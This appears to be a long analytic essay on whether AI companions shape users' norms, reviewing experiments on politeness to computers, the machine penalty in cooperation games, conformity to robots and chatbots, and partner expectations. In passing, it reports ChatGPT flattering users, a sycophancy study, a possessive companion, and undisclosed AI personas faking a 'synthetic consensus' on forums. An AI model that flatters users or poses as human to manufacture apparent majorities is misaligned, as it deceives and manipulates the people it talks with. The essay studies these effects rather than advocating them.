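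But companion conversations are not completely private. Users post screenshots and newspapers report on major updates, so by May 2025 it was widely known that ChatGPT had been flattering people. This was common knowledge about a machine, though, and people could not infer from it that their friends now expected flattery. A company could come closer to common knowledge of what people expect from each other by putting the same character in group chats or public feeds, where people can see each other react. Some norms also need to be shared by only a few people. Two friends can settle between themselves how soon to answer a text, and after one complaint both know that the issue has come up.

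| | Fiction meant to change norms | Synthetic peers | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Producers choose a norm and write toward it | Companies mostly pursue use and approval | Weakens it, because the effect may have no chosen direction |
| Openness of authorship | Audiences know that someone wrote the story, and may know who paid | Users know the company but seldom which behaviours it chose | Strengthens it, because users are less able to discount the influence |
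| Dose | 57 minutes in Mexico, 16 hours over a year in Rwanda | Half an hour a day comes to 16 hours in about a month | Strengthens it |
| Interaction | The audience watches or listens | The user takes part and gets an answer | Strengthens it for habits, less clearly for norms |
| Personalisation | Everyone gets the same character | The character adapts to each user | Mixed, because it may persuade better but spreads no single model |
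| Shared audience | Usually present, and sometimes essential | Mostly absent | Weakens it |

Drama producers and companion companies differ less in openness in practice than in principle. In 1994 a United Nations conference in Cairo agreed that the public should be told when dramas promote particular lifestyles and who sponsors them. But Arias's local partner presented the Mexican serial as part of a plan for a community radio station, without mentioning UNESCO's involvement. Drama producers still have to defend the norms they promote. When people asked Bandura who had the authority to decide what counts as good, he answered that the dramas follow values in United Nations agreements and that countries invite the producers in. A companion company can avoid that question if it has never said which norms it favours.

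The most serious problem for the argument is that AI companions have no shared audience, and the best answer is that they can give each user far more exposure than these experiments did. The people who listened privately in Arias's experiment heard less than an hour of drama, once, about strangers. None of the experiments tested a private serial heard every evening for a year, with a leading character who knew the listener's name.

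## Whether people keep separate norms for machines

The sceptical reply to the standing premise is that a companion could talk to its user every evening and still have no effect on what she expects of people, if she treats everything it does as a fact about machines. Psychologists have studied how people treat machines since the early 1990s, and have found that people can be polite to computers but also ready to exploit them. They know much less about whether people who treat a machine differently from a person also learn less from it.

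### Politeness toward a computer

CASA, the claim that people automatically treat computers as social actors, comes from Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues. They thought it held even for people who deny that a computer deserves such treatment. They argued that the human brain never evolved a separate response for machines, because until very recently only living creatures gave social cues such as praise. Experience with computers should therefore make no difference. If they were right, the sceptic would be wrong, because people couldn't keep separate norms for an AI companion even if they wanted to.

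The best-known test, published in 1994, relied on a common piece of manners. People give a kinder opinion of someone's work when she asks them herself than when a third party asks. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment from the original scripts. It went as follows:

1. The computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. Students believed it was choosing facts to suit them, but they all saw the same ones.
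2. The computer gave them a multiple-choice test of 12 questions.
3. It told every student that 8 of the answers were right, and praised its own teaching as it went through them.
4. The students rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, such as "friendly" and "competent", from 1 to 9. One group did this on the same computer, and another on an identical computer in the next room.

The computer had no face or voice and called itself "this computer" rather than "I". The average rating was 5.6 among the ten students who answered on the same computer and 4.5 among the ten who answered on the other one. Answers on the same computer also varied less, which the original researchers took as a sign of white lies.

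Heyselaar's 2022 replication had 132 participants. Both groups averaged 5.7, and their answers varied by about the same amount. A sample that size would almost certainly have revealed a difference as large as the original one, though it could have missed a small one.

Heyselaar concludes that CASA may hold only for new technology. In the early 1990s the students used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that praised itself was a novelty. She notes that later studies found social responses to devices that were new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005, but not to more familiar ones. The pattern is rather loose, since she counts robots as new in 2016 and familiar in 2021, and a chatbot as already familiar in 2003. If she is right, people may stop treating today's chatbots as social actors within a generation.

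Another explanation she offers is that people now assume computers share data, so participants may have thought the first computer had access to what they typed on the second, and been polite on both. The averages fit this, because 5.7 is close to the polite rating from 1994 and well above the frank one. But Dutch participants in 2022 may use a nine-point scale differently from Stanford undergraduates in the 1990s.

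A desktop computer is a poor proxy for an AI companion. The replication counts against the claim that people will always be polite to any machine with a few social cues, but it does not show how they respond to software that calls itself "I" and says it missed them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that CASA experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. A chatbot with a memory adapts to its user, so by their 500th conversation the user's earlier behaviour has helped shape its responses.

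It is also unclear whether the novelty of companions wears off. Heyselaar cites a three-week study in which people rated a chatbot as less likeable and less intimate after each conversation, but Fabes and colleagues cite a study in which people came to trust and confide more over time. The results may differ because researchers gave the first group a chatbot to talk to, whereas people who form long relationships with chatbots have usually chosen to talk to them.

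### Scripts for machines

In psychology, a script is a learned routine for a familiar situation, such as ordering in a restaurant. According to CASA, people mindlessly apply the scripts they use with each other to machines. In *Building a stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) argue that people may instead develop scripts specific to machines, because people, technologies and the ways they interact have all changed since the 1990s. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might learn to skip the greeting, change the subject abruptly, and ask for a different answer without apologising.

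In Heyselaar's account, social responses depend on novelty, so they should fade as people get used to a machine. If people instead build scripts for machines, the responses may remain social but follow their own rules. The second account seems to fit companions better, since some people are affectionate with a companion for years. A user could be fond of her companion, say goodnight to it, and still follow rules with it that she would never follow with a friend.

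The sceptic's argument depends on people having specific scripts for machines, but these may not be fully separate from the scripts they use with each other. People also have different scripts for colleagues and family, and a bad year at work can still change how someone behaves at home.

### What people give machines and what they accept from them

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that did the same job equally well. The agents included chatbots, animated characters and robots, and a hidden person operated some of them. The meta-analysis used 468 effect sizes from 146 of these studies.

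The table gives selected results in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative number means people showed less of the response toward agents than toward humans.

| Response | Pooled difference | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
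| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Saying that one trusts the partner | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Relying on the partner in practice | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |
| Social alignment, such as taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |

People were substantially less prosocial towards agents than towards humans. If generosity follows a bell curve, the average person dealing with an agent was less generous than about three quarters of the people dealing with a human. But people relied on agents, confided in them and adjusted to them about as much as they did with humans. This adjustment, called social alignment, includes taking a partner's advice and matching its speech or movements. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value agents as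 much as humans for their usefulness, but less in their own right.

These results are a baseline from before modern chatbots. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and no study using generative AI met the criteria for inclusion. Most involved a single meeting in a laboratory or online, and no participant had confided in the same agent for a year. The review also covered only adults, although teenagers are among the users people worry about most.

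When people only imagined dealing with an agent, they rated qualities such as its empathy and attentiveness 0.71 standard deviations lower than a human's, but there was no reliable difference when they dealt with one in real time. Although only five studies used imagined partners, the gap suggests that people distinguish more sharply between humans and machines when thinking about the difference than when in a conversation. Surveys may therefore overstate the distinction people make in practice.

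### The machine penalty and when it shrinks

The machine penalty is the lower cooperation people show toward partners they believe to be machines. It is hard to measure with real machines; people may cooperate less with a machine only because it plays badly. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having nearly 2,000 people play in all-human groups of four and falsely telling some groups that all their partners were machines.

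The game had 20 rounds. In each round, players decided how much money to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player did best by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in. People who thought their partners were machines contributed an average of 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens a round.

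In some versions, players could pay to reward or punish each other. Either option alone raised contributions, but the gap closed only when players had both. Makovi and colleagues tentatively explain this by how people responded to rewards. Those who believed they were playing with machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could get away with. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible, although players used only 2 to 4 percent of their chances to punish. People were also less willing to reward supposed machines, using 47 percent of their chances to do so when rewards were the only option, compared with 73 percent for humans.

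People seem to withhold cooperation from machines because they feel less obliged to return it, not because they expect machines to cheat. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* describes experiments by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues in which people expected artificial agents to be as cooperative as humans, but exploited them more than they exploited humans. One of its examples is a driver who would give way to another driver but not to a self-driving car.

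Part of this may be sensible, since a machine has no use for money. In one online experiment with 1,198 people, participants treated a machine partner considerably better when they knew a person would receive its winnings. Culture may also matter. In one comparison, Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans and felt bad only about exploiting humans, while Japanese participants treated both alike.

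The penalty also depends on how the machine behaves. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play prisoner's dilemma games, either with each other or with agents built on language models. Players had a new partner each round, knew whether it was a human or a machine, and exchanged messages with it before choosing. The researchers gave each agent one of three characters. Selfish agents pursued their own interest, cooperative agents tried to help their partner, and fair agents balanced the two interests, slightly favoring their own.

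Only the fair agents, which sometimes broke their promises, got as much cooperation as humans did. People cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents, which always kept theirs. Participants also earned a bonus for guessing how often other people had cooperated with the same kind of agent. Their guesses were highest for the fair agents, even higher than people's guesses for human pairs. Participants' guesses predicted their own cooperation better than anything else the researchers measured. For the cooperative agents, participants were split between those who thought others would return the kindness and those who thought others would exploit it.

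This is probably the clearest sign that people can form a norm about machines, at least in the descriptive sense. But the norm concerned how to treat a certain kind of agent, not how people should treat each other. The result is also a little awkward for companies that sell patient companions, because a companion that always gives and never asks for anything resembles the cooperative agents that people felt freest to let down.

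Conversation may also remove the penalty in repeated games. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so games lasted five rounds on average. People playing GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they could not talk to it, 84 percent when they chatted once before the game, and 85 percent when they chatted before every round. People who chatted with another human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who did so with the AI, though this difference was only marginally significant and was no longer reliable by the last three games.

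The experiment shows that people who can talk to a machine need not cooperate with it less than with a human. It does not show that conversation removed a penalty that would otherwise have appeared, because it had no group of human pairs who could not talk. Players may still have followed different rules with the AI than with a human. Tit for tat, which means copying the other player's last move, was the most common strategy with a human partner and fitted 40 percent of those players. It fitted none of the players with an AI partner, whose most common strategy was to cooperate whatever the AI did. Anwar and Georgalos warn that these estimates are rough, because there was so little defection for players to respond to.

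GPT-5.2 received much better treatment than Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents, perhaps because it would meet the same player again and retaliated when mistreated. A typical companion has a longer history with its user than GPT-5.2 had with its players, but it seldom penalizes the user for neglecting it.

Whether people apply separate norms to machines also depends on the setting and on whether they know they are dealing with one. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no detectable penalty when one of four group members was labelled as an AI and players saw only the group's total contribution. In experiments led by Fabian Dvorak, people withheld trust when they knew that AI was involved but behaved normally when they were unsure, according to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026). Separate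 norms therefore give little protection against an AI persona that readers of a public feed take for a person.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), an October review, treats the penalty as a recurring finding but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. On the evidence above, the penalty is real, but it is largest when a machine cannot reply and much smaller when it can talk, remember and respond.

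### Judging a machine by the human rule

Games show what people do, but researchers have to guess which norms people have in mind. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked about norms directly. In their first experiment, 1,153 British adults rated the social appropriateness of each of the 11 ways someone could split £10 with a stranger. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed and not just their own opinion. This measure comes close to Bicchieri's definition of a norm. Half the participants rated splits chosen by a person, and the other half rated splits chosen by a language model on that person's behalf.

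Both groups rated an equal split the most appropriate, so the rule was the same. But participants judged most offers less appropriate when they came from the model. On a scale from −1 to 1, ratings were 0.10 to 0.21 lower for every split that gave the stranger £7 or less, including 0.20 lower for the equal split.

In the second experiment, 1,505 American adults judged whether it was appropriate to reject an offer when doing so would leave both sides with nothing. They found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but made no such distinction for stingy offers. They also found it about as acceptable for a model to reject a person's offer as for a human to do so. Participants apparently accepted a machine enforcing fairness, although the researchers had expected them to object.

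The study only partly supports the sceptic. People did apply different standards to machines, but they seem to have started from the human rule and judged the machine more harshly, rather than treating its behaviour as exempt from human rules, as they might with a cash machine. However, the model was always acting for a person, so some of the disapproval may have been for someone who left a moral decision to software. Users usually see a companion as acting only for itself.

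### Owing less and learning less

The machine penalty concerns what people think they owe a machine, while the standing premise concerns what they learn from one. A hotel guest may leave wet towels on the floor, which she would never do at a friend's house, because she owes the hotel less. After a month there, she may still come home and find her own bathroom shabby, having learned a standard from a place to which she felt almost no obligation.

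The woman with the slow friend could do the same. She may close the chat in the middle of her companion's reply without guilt and never ask how it is, and in an experiment she would show a large machine penalty. She could still get used to instant answers.

The fiction experiments point the same way, since the listeners in Rwanda owed the characters in *New Dawn* nothing and still changed how they behaved with their neighbours. The last row of the table is further evidence, because people took advice from agents, and adapted to them in other ways, as much as they did with humans. In the experiments on sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues, a flattering reply changed people's view of their own quarrel whether they believed it came from a person or an AI. Taking a machine's advice about one quarrel is different from treating its conduct as a standard for friends, but it does show that people can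 feel they owe a machine less than they owe a person and still take what it tells them as seriously.

Users may even learn from a companion that they owe nothing in return. A user who can talk for an hour without having to listen is practising a relationship in which she has no duties. If she carried anything over to her friends, it might be the habit of not asking about their day. The penalty would then spread to her friendships rather than stop habits from carrying over. This is speculation, because none of the games above measured how people treated their friends afterwards.

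### Whether separate scripts also block learning

A sceptic can accept that people who owe machines less do not necessarily learn less from them, and still argue that separate scripts for machines and people keep both obligations and lessons from carrying over. People learn what to expect from particular kinds of things. A tourist who drives on the left for a month gets good at it, but drives on the right when she comes home. Similarly, a user may learn a lot from her companion, but only about companions. She comes to expect instant answers from the app while still expecting friends to take until the next afternoon. On this view, more use would strengthen the separation, because practice teaches her how the two differ.

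The reply is that people have far more contact with a companion than with most friends, so even a small leak between the two scripts could matter. Suppose a woman gets 10 replies from friends in a week, after an average of five hours, and 100 from her companion, with no delay. Let *c* be the weight she gives one of the companion's replies, relative to one from a friend, when she forms an expectation of how soon *friends* will answer. The delay she comes to expect from them, in hours, is:

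(10 × 5) / (10 + 100*c*)

If the scripts are completely separate, *c* is 0 and she correctly expects a reply in five hours. If *c* is 0.01, she expects one in about four and a half hours and would hardly notice the difference. If *c* is 0.1, she expects one in two and a half hours, and her friends start to seem slow although they reply as quickly as before. The sceptic's argument therefore holds only if the separation is nearly complete. The numbers are invented, and the effect would be smaller if people counted evenings instead of messages, or if each late reply from a friend corrected the expectation.

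None of the studies above measures *c*. The politeness experiments, the cooperation games and the norm elicitation all test how people treat or judge machines. Wang and colleagues did ask about norms, but only about how others would behave toward an agent.

A better test would randomly assign people to companions that differ in one respect, such as whether they reply at once or after a few hours. Two months later, researchers would ask participants how soon a companion should reply. They would also ask how soon most people of the same age expect a *friend* to reply, and pay for answers that match the most common one, as Niszczota and Antoniou did. They would then record how participants responded to a late message from a real friend. The strong sceptic predicts that the groups would differ only in their answers about companions. If they also differed on the other two measures, participants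 would be applying scripts learned with companions to people. Carry-over trials, which look for changes in how people treat each other after using a chatbot, test part of this.

A finding of no difference would support the sceptic only if the study were large enough to rule out small effects. It would be more convincing if a second group, who got the same instant replies from a partner they believed was human, did come to expect more of their friends. That would show that people can learn to expect quick replies from a chat partner, and that knowing the partner is a machine stops them. Researchers could also compare new users with experienced ones. If people gradually build separate scripts for machines, any effect on what they expect of friends should shrink after the first few months. The effect would grow with use if people carried expectations over from machines to friends.

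## Whether artificial group members change what people think is normal

A user could learn a lot from a companion without counting it as part of her reference group. Several researchers have tested whether people can come to include machines in that group, usually by surrounding a person with robots or chatbots that all agree. People sometimes go along with the machines, but they can do so without changing their minds about what is normal.

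Suppose the woman with the slow friend joins a group chat with five AI characters, which all say that friends should answer a text the same day. She might agree during the chat and then forget about it, or she might feel that the characters would think less of her if she disagreed. She might also infer that people in general expect an answer the same day. Only this inference would change what she thinks is normal. Expecting the characters' disapproval might eventually matter too, but at first it would only teach her what to say in front of them.

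### Robots and the line test

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room worked for Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant spoke. According to *The power of social influence*, participants answered wrongly in 36.8 percent of those rounds, and 44 close replications averaged 25 percent. Participants could see the right answer, so the usual explanation is that they did not want to stand out.

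Adults do not seem to conform to robots as they do to people. In *A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014), people conformed to human peers but not to robot peers, in both visual and verbal tasks. In *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), 60 adults took the line test alone, with three people or with three small humanoid robots. The human peers made them much less accurate, while the robots made no detectable difference. With only 20 adults in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

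Vollmer and colleagues also tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, who responded differently. Those who sat with the robots made more mistakes than those who were alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong, and 74 percent of their wrong answers in those rounds matched the robots'. No children took the test with human peers, so the study doesn't show whether classmates would have influenced them more. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots in. That would not be very reassuring, since robots usually belong to a person or organisation, as Vollmer and colleagues point out.

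Adults sometimes follow robots when the right answer is unclear. For *Humans Conform to Robots* (2018), Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues had 30 people play a card game with three robots. In each round, players heard a word, such as "irony", and chose the drawing that fitted it best. Half of the participants then saw which drawings the robots had picked, and everyone could change their answer. When all three robots disagreed with them, participants who saw the robots' picks switched to the robots' choice 29 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who did not see them.

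None of them gave peer pressure as the reason. Most said that the robots might be better at the game, or that a majority is usually right. They also lost trust in the robots quickly, following them in only 29 percent of the next such rounds after switching to a wrong answer, compared with 55 percent after switching to a right one. However, the participants who saw the robots' choices did report more pressure on a rating scale. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, a later paper by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues on an experiment with 63 people, attributed conformity to both pressure and information.

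*Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students and a robot that made mistakes in mathematics, cites research which found that pressure to fit in was more common with humans, but that people took information from computers, robots and humans to a similar degree. Questions about what friends owe each other are more like the card game than the line test, because nobody can check the answer by looking. The line test therefore probably understates how much a companion could influence such opinions, provided its user thinks it knows something about friendship.

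### Groups of chatbots that agree

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 adults discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The participants knew that the chatbots were AI. The researchers used the same arguments in each condition, with either one chatbot making all of them or several taking turns.

People facing three chatbots that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points toward the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while people facing one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five chatbots did not shift opinions reliably more than one did, perhaps because people felt pushed and resisted.

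More chatbots did make people feel more pressure to agree, with an average rating of about 3.8 on a seven-point scale for five chatbots and 2.9 for one. One participant compared the chatbots to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". But only 6 of the 30 people facing five chatbots mentioned any pressure when asked directly. Some of the pressure may also have come from the chatbot that hosted the discussion, which pointed out that the others agreed with each other.

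By contrast, people did not treat the agreement of several chatbots as better evidence than the opinion of one. Song and colleagues suggest that people see AI agents as drawing on the same system or data, so hearing a view from several of them adds nothing new. This is sensible, and it weakens one advantage of controlling many copies of a peer. A user who knows that a company can change every copy at once has reason to count five copies as one source. In the earlier example of a person with five synthetic peers, each would then have a weight of only a fifth.

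An experiment by some of the same researchers comes closer to measuring norms. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) asked people how much of their payment, from nothing to $5, they would donate to Save the Children. Participants then discussed donating with five openly artificial agents and answered again. The agents' supposed ethnicity, gender, age and occupation were similar to the participant's own in some discussions and different in others.

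The average intended gift rose from $0.23 to $1.04 among people with matched agents, and from $0.16 to $0.38 among people with unmatched agents. In the matched group, 8 of 13 people raised their gift, compared with 4 of 16 in the unmatched group. People with matched agents also felt more pressure. One wrote, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same." If the difference is real, people respond to a machine's invented identity even when they know it is invented, and a company could make its characters more influential at almost no cost.

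The sample was tiny, though. In a group of 13, one person going from $0 to $5 would raise the average by 38 cents, nearly half of the increase. The study also had no comparison group without agents. The agents argued for donating, so people might have offered just as much after reading the same arguments on a page or thinking about the charity for longer.

The questions about norms also concerned the agents' own group. Participants with matched agents agreed more strongly that the group's members donated and thought people should donate. But they had just watched five agents say so, so their answers don't show that they expected more generosity from people. Feng and colleagues could have tested this by asking participants to guess how much the other human participants had given.

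### One bot among several people

A machine might have more influence as one member of a human group than as part of a group of machines. Mutzner and colleagues had 236 people, in groups of three humans and one bot, play ten rounds of a common-pool game like the one Makovi and colleagues used. In each round, every player had 100 tokens to keep or contribute. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average, depending on the group.

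The label made almost no difference. People gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less when they thought the bot was an AI, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens (5 percent of each player's budget) in either direction. Players' beliefs about what others had given, and about what others thought they should give, were also nearly the same under both labels. People in the AI groups reported trying slightly less to match the group's expectations, but this was the only reliable difference among several survey questions about the group, so it may be chance.

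The bot's behaviour also made little difference. In a group of four, a bot that gives everything raises the average contribution by 25 tokens compared with one that gives nothing, but the human players gave similar amounts in both cases. Each player saw only the group's total, so they could not tell how much each member had given, and the two other humans' contributions diluted the bot's effect on that total.

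The experiment shows that people treated a supposed AI and a supposed human alike in a setting where neither had much influence. This counts against the idea that people automatically exclude a machine from the group, and it contrasts with the machine penalty in other games. But it cannot show that a bot changes a norm. To test that, researchers would need a bot whose conduct changed what the humans did or believed, and they would have to compare the size of that change when the bot was labeled an AI and when it was labeled a human.

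*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) gives more direct evidence that artificial members can change a convention. Agents built on language models changed the expressions that human groups came to share, even though the agents had no special role such as mediator. The change built up from small adjustments that each made sense at the time. Where groups converged strongly, they settled on more abstract and less informative expressions, and people resisted the agents' wording least.

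People who have to coordinate with a machine have a reason to adapt to it even if they don't see it as a peer. AI members of a work team or group chat could therefore influence how everyone else talks. A private companion has less of this influence because it deals only with its user.

### An AI that changes its mind

A companion could also influence its user by reacting to something alongside her. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people in Japan chat with an AI that tried to persuade them to eat more healthily. For three quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined the chat as another target of persuasion. Yuu expressed doubts at first. In two of the three conditions with Yuu, it switched to agreeing in the third of five turns, and in the other it kept expressing doubts. Some participants also chatted with Yuu beforehand.

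People's own acceptance rose sharply at the turn where Yuu, the second AI, gave in. But the comparison with people who had no second AI does not fully support the paper's title. People who had chatted with Yuu and then saw it persuaded changed their attitudes 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than people whose Yuu stayed doubtful, but not reliably more than people who never met Yuu. The clearest result is that an AI peer can make someone else's persuasion less effective, since the doubtful Yuu reduced attitude change by 0.36 points compared with having no Yuu.

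The doubtful Yuu kept raising objections, and people may have found them reasonable instead of conforming. Before the conversation, participants had also practised judging whether an AI had been persuaded, which gave them a strong hint about what to watch for.

The small talk result is the most relevant to companions. When Yuu was persuaded, people who had chatted with it for five turns beforehand changed their attitudes 0.43 points more than those who had not. The effect might be larger for companion users, who have chatted far more, though the experiment cannot show whether it keeps growing. The experiment also measured what people wanted for their own diets, not what they thought other people ate.

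### Members that nobody knows are artificial

Labels matter much more in public feeds, where readers count accounts to judge what is normal. Suppose 10 of the 30 people in an online forum favour a new rule of manners, and a company adds 15 personas that favour it too. If nobody knows the personas are artificial, support appears to be 25 out of 45, or 56 percent, so a minority view looks like the majority view. If the personas are labelled and readers give each one a fifth of the weight they give a person, support appears to be 39 percent. If readers ignore the labelled personas entirely, it stays at 33 percent.

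Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, call such a false majority a "synthetic consensus". They describe how one operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, vary their wording and adapt to replies. By posting and liking posts in many communities, the personas could make a view seem to have support from independent people across those communities, which would mislead readers who judge support in the usual way.

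Undisclosed AI accounts have already taken part in real discussions. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers ran such accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum, from November 2024 to March 2025. The experiment became public only in late April, when the forum's moderators disclosed it. The accounts were trying to win arguments rather than fake a majority.

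A synthetic consensus is much less certain to work on a large scale. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms, markets and governments respond. They also note that Russia's human-run campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that one percent of users saw 70 percent of its content. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, published in October 2026, reports that the components of AI swarms are emerging but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use.

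Hidden personas could also undermine their own influence. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to trust other users less once they realise how much online speech may come from AI. Readers would then discount real people along with the personas, and would learn less from a forum about what people think.

Telling people that a bot is AI does not remove every kind of influence it has. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that the bot did so even when participants knew it was AI. But readers can adopt a bot's argument without counting the bot as another person who holds the view.

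### How much a synthetic peer counts

Nobody has measured how much weight people give a peer they know is artificial when they judge what others do or approve of, and it probably varies with the question. Adults seem to give a group of robots almost no weight when they can see the answer for themselves, and some weight when they can't. Several chatbots can make a person feel outnumbered without convincing her that many people agree with the chatbots. An adult with one private companion therefore probably gives it much less weight than a human friend. Young children may give a companion more weight than adults do, and readers who mistake a persona for a person would give it the same weight as a human.

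A companion may not need to count as a peer, though, because it can also tell its user what people do. Song and colleagues distinguish between norms that chatbots create by stating opinions as their own and norms that a computer passes on, as in a message that half of people recycle their waste. If a companion remarks that most people would be hurt by such a late reply, its user only has to think that it knows what her group is like, even if she doesn't see it as a member. A company could change how often its companions make such remarks, and it would need only one companion per user. None of these experiments tested this.

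## What companions do to expectations of friends and partners

A companion can also change what its user wants from people without telling her anything about them. If it listens better than anyone she knows, she may start to expect more of her partner and become less happy with their relationship, even though the relationship has not changed. Social psychologists developed a simple way to describe this effect long before AI companions existed.

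### The comparison level

In 1959 John Thibaut and Harold Kelley proposed that people judge a relationship against a standard, which they called the comparison level. People form this standard from their own past relationships and the ones they see around them. Satisfaction is what a person gets from the relationship minus the standard, so two people with equally attentive partners may not be equally satisfied.

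Suppose a woman rates her partner 6 out of 10 for responsiveness, meaning how well he listens and reacts to what she tells him. Her past relationships average 5, so her satisfaction is 6 − 5 = +1. She then starts using a companion that she rates 9. If it gets 40 percent of the weight in her standard and her past relationships get the other 60 percent, the new standard is:

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6

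Her satisfaction falls to 6 − 6.6 = −0.6, although her partner behaves as before. If she does not think of the companion as a relationship, it gets no weight and her satisfaction does not change. In this example, she becomes dissatisfied only if the companion's weight is above 25 percent.

A companion raises a person's standard for friends and partners by the gap between its rating and their old standard, multiplied by the weight they give it. At a weight of 40 percent, a companion rated 9 adds 2.4 points for someone whose past relationships averaged 3, but only 0.8 points for someone whose average was 7. At equal weight, the companion therefore raises expectations more for the person whom others have treated worse.

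Thibaut and Kelley distinguished satisfaction with a relationship from the decision to leave it, which they thought depended on the best alternative, such as another partner or living alone. People may stay in a relationship that dissatisfies them because they expect anything else to be worse, or leave a satisfying one for something better. A companion can therefore weaken a relationship just by being an alternative, even if the user never holds her partner to its standard. Similarly, many people now use cash machines instead of visiting bank clerks, though few expect clerks to work the same hours. Separate norms for machines would protect partners from an unfair comparison, but wouldn't stop users from replacing their partners with companions.

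It is also unclear how many people would give a companion a 9. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025), a review by relationship scientists, describes a survey of 101 Replika users. They were more satisfied with Replika than with a close friend, colleague or acquaintance, but not more satisfied than with a close family member. The review also describes an experiment in which people talked for 20 minutes with either Replika or another person. The chatbot conversations were the most positive in tone, yet participants found the humans more responsive and likeable. Smith and colleagues suggest that approval is worth less when a partner always gives it.

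A single score also does not show what companions cannot do, such as bring food to someone who is ill. Users' standards might rise only for listening.

### What users say about partners

The most detailed accounts come from *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, for which Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed eight women and eight men by video, in the United States and elsewhere. They were almost certainly the same young adults with AI partners who took part in the researchers' study of how companions behave, because both studies had the same number of participants and covered the same products. Most also completed a diary, but it asked them to look back over the relationship, so none of them recorded their expectations before it began.

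Some participants had raised their standards for listening, in ways that seem reasonable. One woman started using Character.AI after a breakup with a man who, she said, never listened. The bot did, and this changed her idea of whom she wanted to date. A man whose mother had never known how to comfort him decided he needed a partner who could.

Other changes were less reasonable. The same man wished for a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he admitted that this was unrealistic. Another participant called Grok a "perfect system" he could judge people against, and said he now noticed their faults immediately. A woman whose companion played a multimillionaire with a sports car thought for a while that such men might be easy to find.

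Her companion was also possessive, and she said it had taught her to avoid possessive men. If users simply took companions as models, she should have become more tolerant of jealousy. Another participant's companion encouraged him to live his own life, whereas his former girlfriend had objected to him talking to anyone. He came to see the companion's behaviour as healthier. A jealous companion and an easy-going one therefore both made users less accepting of possessiveness, which is some evidence against the claim that a company can choose what users learn by choosing how a companion behaves.

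The comparison level fits one case particularly badly. By that measure, a woman who called her companion "pretty much my ideal type" should have become harder to please. Instead, she said she could now accept a marriage arranged by her family, even one without love, because she had already had an ideal relationship. She seems to have stopped looking to a future husband for romance and so would ask less of him. Another participant said her standards had risen slightly, but that seeing people regularly reminded her what they could realistically do.

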